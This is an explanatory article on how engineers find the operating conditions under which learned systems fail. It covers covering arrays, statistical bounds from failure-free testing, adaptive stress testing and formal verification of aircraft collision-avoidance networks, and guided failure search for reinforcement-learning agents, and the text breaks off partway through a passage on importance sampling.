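# Finding the operating conditions under which AI systems fail

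## What a failure envelope is and why it cannot be mapped by testing everything

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Its makers learn what it does mainly by testing it, and it can pass all their tests and still fail consistently under a particular combination of circumstances. An operating condition is any circumstance, or combination of circumstances, in which people use the system, such as the weather, a road layout, a hospital, the wording of a prompt or a software version. Finding the conditions that cause failure is a problem for validation, which checks a finished or nearly finished system on data or scenarios not used in its training. The methods come from aviation, software testing and statistics, and much of the vocabulary is older than machine learning.

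The idea of a failure envelope comes from the flight envelope of an aircraft. On a plot of altitude against speed, the flight envelope is the curve enclosing the combinations at which the aircraft can hold level flight. The left edge is the stall speed, below which the wing no longer carries the weight. The top is the ceiling, where the air is too thin for the aircraft to climb further, and the right edge is the top speed. A list of separate limits can't describe the envelope because the limits depend on one another. Stall speed rises with altitude, for example, so a speed that is safe near the ground can be too slow higher up. A failure envelope is the same kind of boundary for any system, dividing the operating conditions that the system handles from those in which it fails.

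An aircraft's envelope has few dimensions and physics keeps its edge fairly smooth, so a modest number of test flights can trace it. A learned system's envelope has many dimensions and no guarantee of a smooth edge. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that the safety of these systems depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between the responses to those examples. Some algorithms do not behave that way, so a system can fail in isolated pockets surrounded by conditions it handles well.

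A failure region is a connected or describable set of conditions in which the system fails much more often than elsewhere. The failure rate is the share of inputs in use on which the system fails. Suppose a pedestrian detector always fails in one combination of light and clothing, that this combination makes up one input in 10,000, and that the detector is otherwise perfect. Its failure rate of 0.01% looks excellent, even though it fails every time under those conditions.

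Makers usually state the conditions for which they designed a system, known as its operational design domain. The standard definition, from the driving automation standard SAE J3016, covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as well as traffic and road characteristics. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object that people write such domains in human terms, while a neural network works on arrays of numbers. For example, an object detector labelled a mural on a building as a bus, an error that nobody could have predicted from a list of weather and road types. They also warn against assuming that fog and rain are hard for a network in the same way that they are hard for people. They propose probing the trained network to find its actual domain, though they are unsure how feasible that is.

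### Counting the combinations

Testing every combination of operating conditions to find a failure envelope can take too long to be practical. If ten factors, such as rain, light, speed and traffic density, each have five levels, there are 9,765,625 (5^10) combinations. At one simulated minute each, a single computer would need between 18 and 19 years to test them all.

A company with a thousand computers could run all of these tests in a week. But ten factors at five levels describe a street very coarsely. With twenty factors, there are 5^20 combinations, about 95 trillion, and the same computers would need some 180,000 years. Dividing each factor into finer levels has a similar effect.

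The number of possible inputs is far larger for systems that take in images. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, consider colour images of 1200 by 1200 pixels, with three channels per pixel and 256 values per channel. There are more than 10^6,000,000 such images. Nearly all of them look like noise, but a conservative lower bound on the number that a camera could capture is still 10^400.

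Ordinary software has two alternatives to brute-force testing, but both are difficult to apply to AI systems. The first is used in aviation, where developers must show that every condition inside every decision in the code independently affects the outcome. According to *Autonomous Systems*, a page from NIST, the US standards and measurement institute, a neural network has few written decisions to check because its behaviour depends on connections formed from data. The second alternative is mathematical proof. The National Academies judged in 2025 that proof methods covered only narrow classes of disturbance and did not scale to large networks, so "verification is forced to rely on testing". But the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells military test teams that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible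 for many AI components, partly because models are sensitive to small changes in input and have many parameters.

### Designed experiments and covering arrays

Testers have a standard economy for large spaces. In a designed experiment they choose a small set of runs so that each run informs them about many factors at once. One common design is the covering array, a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor. In a pairwise array, any two columns taken together contain every possible pair of settings at least once. NIST gives a small example with four two-level factors, which needs five tests where the full set has sixteen. With driving conditions filled in, it looks like this:

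| Test | Light | Road surface | Road shape | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | straight | empty |
| 2 | day | wet | bend | crowded |
| 3 | night | dry | bend | crowded |
| 4 | night | wet | straight | crowded |
| 5 | night | wet | bend | empty |

The five tests cover every pair of conditions, such as night with a dry road or a bend with an empty pavement. But only the first test combines daylight with a dry road, and its pavement is empty, so a car that fails only in daylight on a dry road beside a crowd would pass all five.

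The reduction in runs grows with the number of factors. Ten factors with five settings each form 45 pairs of factors, and each of these has 25 pairs of settings, which makes 1,125 pairs of settings to cover. One run covers 45 of them, so at least 25 runs are necessary. The true minimum is a little higher. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 29 runs as the smallest possible number for seven five-level factors, and ten factors need at least as many. A few dozen runs are enough for ten factors, compared with 9.8 million to test every combination.

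The untested share of combinations also grows. Any four of the ten factors have 5^4 = 625 joint settings, and forty runs can include at most forty of these, or 6%, so the tests will probably miss a failure that requires four particular settings at once. NIST attributes one such failure, the fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, to a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

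How much this matters depends on how many factors real failures involve. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in its studies of software faults between 1999 and 2004, one or two factors caused most failures, progressively fewer failures involved three or more, and nearly all involved at most six. NIST therefore recommends arrays that cover all four-way to six-way combinations. At five levels per factor, six-way coverage takes at least 5^6 = 15,625 runs, which is feasible in a fast simulator but impractical on a test track. The six-factor limit is an observation about software faults, and no theorem shows that it holds for learned systems. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, lists it as an assumption of the method.

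A 2025 study of an autonomous rescue vessel shows how testing a small sample of conditions saves effort but can miss failures. In *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues used a simulator from the Norwegian company Kongsberg to find when the vessel would fail to detect a ship in distress. They first ran sixteen simulations, varying twelve factors across two levels each. Six factors made a difference, including camera resolution and the distance between the ship and its reported position. They then ran 25 simulations for each of two camera resolutions, varying six factors across five levels each to represent the sea, the weather and the ship's movement. The vessel missed the ship in seven runs with the high-resolution camera and in one run with the low-resolution camera.

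The team next tested narrower ranges around suspicious settings, using arrays of eight runs. For the low-resolution camera, one of the eight failed, and they ran tests closer to that point to measure the size of the failure region. Every run failed when they shifted the factors by 0.08% of their ranges, but every run succeeded at 0.16%. Haugen and colleagues put the probability of failure within the area they had searched at 0.8 to 1.6%, but this compares widths along a single axis. If the region is equally narrow in all six directions, it fills less than one part in ten billion of the searched volume. A regular grid fine enough to be sure of hitting it would need about 300 levels per factor, or more than 10^14 runs. The data do not show whether the eight-run array hit it by luck or because the space contains many such regions.

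To check the method on the high-resolution camera, the team compared its eight-run array with all 64 combinations of the same settings. The array produced six failures and the full set produced 40. The array's failure rate roughly matched the full set's (75% against 62.5%), but it missed most of the failing combinations. The full set also revealed interactions among more than two factors, which the team had expected to be insignificant when choosing its arrays. The whole study took 259 runs, where full sets would have taken 52,315. The team reports that changing one factor at a time from the default settings would have found none of the failures. They recommend the approach for systems that are not safety-critical, which seems right.

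The vessel is a single simulated case. Wan and Wang (2026) made a much larger measurement on learned models in *M3-Test*. They asked four small open vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, 1,500 questions under every combination of five kinds of image damage and five kinds of text damage, each at four strengths. Because they ran all 400 joint conditions for each question, they could count what any smaller test plan would have missed. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly whenever only the image or only the text was damaged, 26 to 29% were answered wrongly under at least one joint condition, although fewer than 0.6% of the joint answers to those questions were wrong. Pairwise arrays, which spread 25 runs evenly over pairs of settings, found on average only 53 to 57% of the vulnerable questions. A test order based on where other models had failed found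 about 80% with the same number of queries. Pairwise arrays are a sensible way to start when nothing is known about earlier failures, but using that knowledge is more effective when it is available.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose that testers give up on covering the space and sample it, drawing inputs at random from real use. If the system never fails, how low must its failure rate be? Call the true rate p. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

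(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

This is harmless for a film recommender but disastrous for any system on which lives depend. To support a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless car would have to drive.

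Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, made this argument about flight-control programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They use a stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which is one failure in about 10^10 hours. They calculate that testers should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for a single failure with one copy of the system on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A proper estimate would take longer still, because a single failure is very little evidence.

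Most of Butler and Finelli's paper is about ways around this result. In one, developers test the system, fix each bug they find, and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli apply this method to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as developers removed six bugs. On the fitted trend, the program would meet the requirement after developers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

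Redundancy is another way to try to reduce the testing needed. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails once in a million runs independently of the others, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But the programs' failures may not be independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single system fails rarely enough.

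Simulators can run faster than real time, and computing has become cheap. A million simulated copies would cut 1.14 million years of testing to about one. Butler and Finelli accept that a slow system is feasible to test if testers can run it very quickly. But simulated hours count only if the simulator produces conditions in the same proportions as the world does, and its builders know least about the rare combinations.

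The same caution applies to the bound itself, which holds for random draws from real use. Few test sets are that. Goldman and Tsotsos note that all the X-rays taken in one hospital in a year may serve as a random sample for that hospital, and for other hospitals only on the further assumption that their X-rays are alike. Most image collections come from search engines or from volunteers. For these they use a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared error of a measured accuracy:

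error² = ρ² × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here N is the number of images in the whole population, n is the number in the test set, σ² is the variance of the model's success from image to image, and ρ² is the expected squared correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right. If the test set contained half of all images and ρ were only 0.1, the result would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of 100 images. For realistic test sets, which hold a vanishingly small share of all images, the worst case does not improve as n grows. Test scores can still be useful, but a large test set does not by itself guarantee an accurate one. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) similarly warns that test accuracy can inspire too much confidence because it relies on the assumption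 that most future data will resemble past data.

Even a random test set is likely to miss rare conditions. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the chance that a random set of 1,000 misses it is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. By the same rule of three, testers need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Rare conditions are also likely to cause failures because, as the National Academies observe, statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error by improving results on common cases even when that worsens results on rare ones.

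### Why harsher tests are not a shortcut

Makers of physical parts have the same problem, but they can shorten their tests. To avoid waiting twenty years for a bearing to wear out, they run it hotter and under heavier load until it breaks, then calculate its life under normal load. Goldman and Tsotsos examine whether this accelerated testing could work for image networks, and conclude that it cannot give strong evidence of safety. The calculation requires engineers to understand how the part fails and how stress relates to lifetime. Physical modelling often provides this understanding for a bearing. An image network probably has many interacting failure mechanisms, and nobody can list them without testing, which brings back the problem of a biased test set. For example, testing an animal classifier only on well-lit photographs may reveal its weak points in good light but will not show how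 it fails in the dark.

It is also unclear what makes one condition "harsher" than another for a network. Of the questions that the Qwen models answered correctly under all 25 maximum-strength combinations in Wan and Wang's complete grid, they got 11 to 14% wrong under some other combination. This is partly because the stronger text edits could change different letters from the weaker ones, so the strongest version of a disturbance did not include the milder versions. Real conditions can't be assumed to nest this way either, since thick fog is not just light fog with something added.

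Harsh tests are still useful for finding failures. In the same experiment, testing the strongest disturbances first found more vulnerable questions than pairwise arrays did. Testers also deliberately work near the edges of the operational design domain. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* recommends this practice for setting operating limits, but warns that complete coverage of the boundary is hard to achieve. However, if a network passes under harsh conditions, testers cannot infer that it is safe under mild ones.

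### Overfitting and emergence

Besides the number of conditions, two other problems hide failures during validation, and both can make a system look better in tests than it is.

A system can overfit during training, selection or repair, which means it does well on the examples used at that stage but less well on new ones.

- A model can overfit to its training data. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Test photographs from the same source have the same snow, so the score stays high and the failure waits for a bear on grass. (Training can also yield many models with equal scores and different behaviour elsewhere, a situation called underspecification.)
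- Developers can overfit to a test set by using it repeatedly to choose between versions, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting. Some of each winner's advantage is luck on those particular items, so the score climbs while failures on other inputs remain.
- Developers can overfit to known failures when they repair a system. If they retrain it on the cases that went wrong and then retest it on the same cases, it will pass whether it has learned to handle the condition or only those examples, and close variants of the failure survive the repair.

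Emergence is behaviour that was absent or invisible until developers scaled a system up, combined its parts or trained it further. The word has several technical senses. Haugen and colleagues, for instance, distinguish weak emergence, which a simulation reproduces consistently, from strong emergence, which appears inconsistently even in simulation. Their method searches only for the weak kind. For validation, it is more useful to classify emergence by its source.

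- Scale or further training can produce behaviour that a smaller or earlier model did not have, and the tests of that earlier model could not have caught it.
- Interacting parts can fail together when each of them works alone, so that a camera, a planner and a set of brakes all pass their own tests and the failure exists only in the assembled car.
- Sheer volume of use can expose a failure that was there all along. A failure that strikes once in ten million requests has a 99.9% chance of staying out of a 10,000-item test, and in a service that handles ten million requests a day it turns up about once a day.

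## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching a simulator and proving properties

Aircraft collision avoidance is one of the easiest settings for mapping failures, because there are few inputs and failure is precisely defined. Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry TCAS (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a family of successors called ACAS X. ACAS Xa gives climb and descent advisories to the pilots of large aircraft, and ACAS Xu gives turn advisories to unmanned aircraft.

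The designers of ACAS X modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities and earns rewards or penalties. They then used a computer to calculate a score for every advisory in every state on a grid, rather than writing the decision logic by hand. The resulting table for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks occupying less than 3 MB.

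The prototype uses seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers reduced the time until loss of vertical separation to nine discrete values and trained a separate network for each combination of time and previous advisory, which leaves five inputs per network. Each network has 300 hidden units and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The prototype issues the advisory with the lowest score. Weak turns are 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns are 3.

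Failure here means a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The network takes only five numbers with known limits, so its input space is tiny compared with that of camera images. A grid with 100 levels per input has ten billion combinations, which is feasible to check for a network this small. But the grid misses the values between its points. A collision also depends on a sequence of advisories and manoeuvres, so checking single moments does not show whether one will happen.

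### Searching for the most probable collision

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for near mid-air collisions in prototypes of ACAS Xa. These used the table and not neural networks, but the method treats the system as a black box and would work for either. An ordinary simulation draws the pilots' manoeuvres at random from a statistical model of air traffic. In adaptive stress testing, a search agent chooses them:

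1. Testers fix the starting positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft.
2. At each one-second step, the agent chooses the disturbances, which are whatever the simulator would otherwise draw at random. In these experiments, they were the pilots' turns, climbs and speed changes when no advisory dictated them.
3. The simulator moves the aircraft forward. ACAS Xa issues advisories, and the simulated pilots obey the first one after five seconds and later ones after three.
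4. The agent receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability density of the disturbance it chose.
5. When the encounter ends, the agent receives a bonus for a near mid-air collision. If there was none, it loses points equal to the distance at closest approach.
6. The agent restarts the encounter and favours the choices that earned the most before, while still trying some that it has rarely used.

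The total reward for an encounter is therefore

Σ log p(disturbance | state) + (bonus if the aircraft nearly collide, or −miss distance if they do not)

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so once the agent has found a collision, it can increase its reward only by finding a more probable route to one. Without the log-probability term, the search could return an implausible failure, such as a pilot swerving into another aircraft at the last moment. The miss distance helps the agent before it has found a collision by showing which of two safe encounters came closer to one.

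The FAA supplied ACAS Xa as a compiled program, so the testers could not read or reset its internal state. Their agent therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the agent could return to any earlier moment by replaying them.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. The starting positions favoured conflict and the search was designed to find collisions, so this figure is not a failure rate. In almost six million simulated encounters without such a search, near mid-air collisions occurred in about 0.017% with ACAS Xa and 0.022% with TCAS. The team also compared its search with random sampling, giving each the same computing time on a laptop. The search found more near mid-air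 collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none.

Several of the collisions depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay before the pilots responded, so one pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Others happened only when a pilot manoeuvred sharply against an advisory before obeying it. Lee and colleagues considered most of these situations extremely rare in practice.

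The search also found collisions in 25 of 100 encounters among three aircraft. In some, ACAS Xa instructed all three pilots to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft converged without gaining vertical separation. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. This failure emerges from the interaction of all three aircraft, so tests with two cannot reveal it. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

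A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and rewards the agent when only one of them fails. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each. They found 28 paths on which only ACAS Xa had a near mid-air collision and, when they reversed the roles, 39 on which only TCAS did. ACAS Xa tends to alert later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending quickly. A replacement can therefore be safer overall and still fail in situations where the old system did not.

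A search that finds no collision does not prove that none exists. The probabilities it assigns to scenarios also depend on the traffic model. For example, the simulated pilots did not react to the early traffic alerts that make real pilots more careful, so the model overestimated the probability of some sudden manoeuvres. The method also does not estimate how often the system fails. Testers need other techniques for that, such as importance sampling.

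### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification can rule out failures that a search might miss. A verifier checks a property, which consists of bounds on a network's inputs and a condition on its outputs. One property that Katz and colleagues checked covers an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. The aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's is at least 960. Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score.

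A solver then looks for an input within the bounds that violates the condition. Engineers can run and inspect any counterexample it finds. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs within the bounds.

The hidden units in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. If the sign of each unit's input were fixed, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, could settle the question. But 300 units have 2^300, or about 10^90, possible combinations of signs.

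Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids trying most combinations of positive and negative unit inputs. It lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule and repairs them one at a time. If it repairs the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case where the unit's input is positive and one where it is negative. It also keeps tightening the bounds on each unit, because a unit whose input can only be positive, or only negative, needs no split.

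A toy network with the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows how this works. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is always zero, so the output cannot fall below zero. The bounds on x alone therefore prove that the output is never below −0.5. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others. However, Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

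They tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on just one:

| Property | Networks proved | Networks with a counterexample | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
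| Intruder close ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Four checks of particular regions | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The checks that finished took about ten days of computing in total. The 35 counterexamples to the second property turned out to be harmless. They arose because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, which the developers decided was acceptable. The counterexample in the last row was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

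The size of the region matters. The property about an approaching intruder covers about one part in 40 million of a network's input space. The property about strong turns covers the entire input space of one network, and Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it.

### Adding the aircraft to the proof

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call such properties "sanity checks". A network can give reasonable advice at one moment and still lead an aircraft into a collision over the next minute. Closed-loop verification addresses this by analysing the network together with the aircraft's motion.

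Julian and Kochenderfer used a verifier to bound the advisories a network could give, then calculated every position the aircraft could reach if their accelerations and turn rates stayed within set limits. If none of these positions is a near mid-air collision, the system is safe within those limits. They proved safety for networks in two simplified systems, one vertical and one horizontal. The vertical analysis assumed an intruder in level flight, and the horizontal one fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. When they widened the limits far enough, they could no longer guarantee safety.

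Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove safety for the ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds. They first modified the system to round positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that each network has a finite number of possible inputs and a computer can run it on the relevant ones. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each. At every step, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the positions from which the network would have given the required advisory. If every path back ends before reaching a valid starting position, the rounded system is safe. If a path reaches one, it is a possible collision, which they replayed on the original networks without rounding.

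Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed the system's advice immediately, and that the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. Even so, the method usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

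They did prove the rounded system safe when the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took about 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. The result is close to the kind of operating limit that pilots use, although the safety proof applies only to the rounded system.

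Bak and Tran also tested the original system with random simulations, in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch found 17 collisions on average. With the aircraft closing vertically, 100 batches found only about seven collisions, so a single batch would probably have found none. Random testing also made the failure region look smaller than it is. At equal altitude, none of the 150 million runs produced a collision with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882.

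### How much proof can cover

These results strongly support using proof where it is feasible, but a proof covers only the stated property and the modelled motion of the aircraft. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that closed-loop proofs need strong assumptions about aircraft dynamics. Such assumptions can fail in flight if a pilot responds late or an intruding aircraft turns. Developers therefore still need flight tests, partly to check whether their simulators are accurate. According to the survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), the operational evaluation of ACAS Xa involved nine months of flights across the United States.

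Rounding errors create a smaller gap. Reluplex uses fast approximate arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards do not fully guarantee its proofs. Newer tools still have this problem. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a counterexample very close to a boundary can be valid or invalid depending on the software that runs the network.

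*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to prove a network safe for an unlimited time, which is a good answer to the objection that verification proofs cover only short periods or isolated sanity checks. The method starts with a rule that specifies which advisories are safe in each situation. Other researchers had already proved this rule safe for an unlimited time, given a model of how aircraft move. A network that always follows the rule is therefore safe for an unlimited time under the same model, so the solver only has to check single moments. When a network breaks the rule, the tool lists every region where this happens instead of stopping at one counterexample.

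Teuber and colleagues applied this to eight networks that give vertical advisories, assuming an intruder in level flight. They proved two safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and for each the tool found between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions in roughly four to five and a half hours. In one, the network reversed an earlier instruction to climb, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

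The analysis mapped all the failures of these six networks within the stated conditions, which no amount of random testing could do. However, it left out "clear of conflict" advisories, and when the intruder was allowed to climb or descend, a partial search found failures even in the two networks that the team had proved safe for level flight. In a separate experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because of unlikely gusts, which they had not noticed in ordinary tests.

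The largest network in this work had 270 ReLUs. Tools that check local robustness can handle hundreds of thousands, but they only check whether any small change to one particular input would change the network's output, so each new input needs its own proof.

Verifiers are improving quickly, as their annual competition shows. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 individual problems. A two-person team built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months using the AI coding agent Claude Code. The 2026 competition's ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each, while its largest image classifier has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. However, a verifier that can handle a larger network may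 not be able to cover all of that network's possible inputs.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts a language model could receive grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^50 texts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only query the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. Proof becomes practical only for sets of inputs with a compact formal description, such as all the texts that follow a simple grammar.

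### Describing a failure region as a rule

Nobody could use a list of 49,428 regions as an operating limit, even if it is complete. Lee and colleagues grouped their collisions into types by hand. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) instead trained a program to describe failures as readable rules.

Their method first runs a sample of tests and measures how clearly each one passes or fails. It then trains several models to predict the results of new tests, and runs the real system only when the best model's prediction is too close to the boundary between passing and failing to trust. Finally, a rule learner looks for conditions that separate the failures from the passes. In one example, an aircraft autopilot should reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. The learned rule is that the autopilot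 fails if the pilot keeps the nose pointing steeply down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds.

This is correct but unsurprising, since an aircraft cannot climb that way. Jodat and colleagues call such failures spurious because they come from invalid test conditions rather than a fault in the system. They mainly wanted to find spurious failures so that testers could avoid wasting compute-intensive simulations on them. The same kind of rule could describe a genuine fault, but an expert would have to tell the two apart. The rules classified 83% of tests correctly on average, and 28% of the tests they marked as failures actually passed. They are useful summaries but would make poor safety limits without further checks. A rule learner also cannot describe a narrow failure region if none of its tests landed there.

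NASA's SYSAI tool produces a similar description in geometric form. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (He, Yu and colleagues) applies it to a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway using images from a camera on its wing. SYSAI varies only a few operating conditions, such as brightness, contrast and the position of dirt on the lens, rather than trying to cover all possible images. It builds a statistical model of when the system is safe and uses it to choose the next simulation, concentrating near the predicted safety boundary. It then fits simple shapes to the boundary so that engineers can understand it.

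The network had been trained on images taken at 9 a.m. in the simulator. It usually kept the aircraft near the centre line until about 1 p.m., after which its success rate fell sharply, probably because the wing then cast a shadow on the runway. In another test by He and colleagues, a small black square placed on the image to represent dirt had little effect in most positions but caused large steering errors near the horizon and the front wheel. As in the autopilot study, some failures needed scrutiny. In one run that SYSAI counted as unsuccessful, the aircraft had run out of fuel before it could move.

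## Simulated driving and walking agents: predicting failures from weaker versions

Lee and colleagues could use the miss distance to guide their search for aircraft collisions. Sometimes testers have no such score because a run only succeeds or fails, and a good agent fails so rarely that random runs reveal almost nothing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) guided their search using the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent.

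The DeepMind team tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In the driving task, the agent steers a car around a track in a racing simulator called TORCS and fails if it hits a wall. Twelve numbers define the shape of the track. In the humanoid task, the agent must keep a simulated body standing and fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. Each run starts from one of about 60 million standing poses. Testers choose only the track or the starting pose, from the same range the agent would meet in ordinary use.

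After nearly 300,000 training runs, the median humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 runs. By the rule of three, testers would need about 330,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is more runs than the training took.

### Learning from the training record

The obvious way to speed up the search is to train a classifier on the agent's failures, but the final agent provides too few of them. Weaker versions fail much more often, and training has already produced the records. The method works as follows:

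1. During training, developers record the starting condition of every run, the stage of training, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed.
2. They discard the earliest runs, when the agent failed very often. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 150,000 driving runs and the last 200,000 humanoid runs.
3. They train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the other recorded information.
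4. To test the final agent, they draw 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, calculate the predicted probability for each, and run the agent only on the highest.
5. If the agent succeeds, they draw a new batch and repeat.

This saves time because making a prediction is much faster than running a simulation. Drawing a new batch each time also protects against errors in the predictor. If testers always ran the single start that looked worst, they might find it harmless and learn nothing more.

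| Median over five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs per failure, using the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler method of rerunning the final agent on every start that had caused a failure during training. This took about 10,000 runs to find a failure for the median humanoid agent and found none for one of the five. In the driving task, fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks that could occur in the test. The final agent handled all of these but still crashed on other tracks, so it had overfitted to the known failures. The predictor can find these other failures because it generalises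 from the recorded starts to new ones.

### Recovering the true failure rate

A guided search exaggerates how often an agent fails. The median humanoid agent failed about once in 33 guided runs, more than 3,000 times its real rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. If a starting condition x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and testers choose it with probability q(x), the estimate from n runs is

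failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × cᵢ

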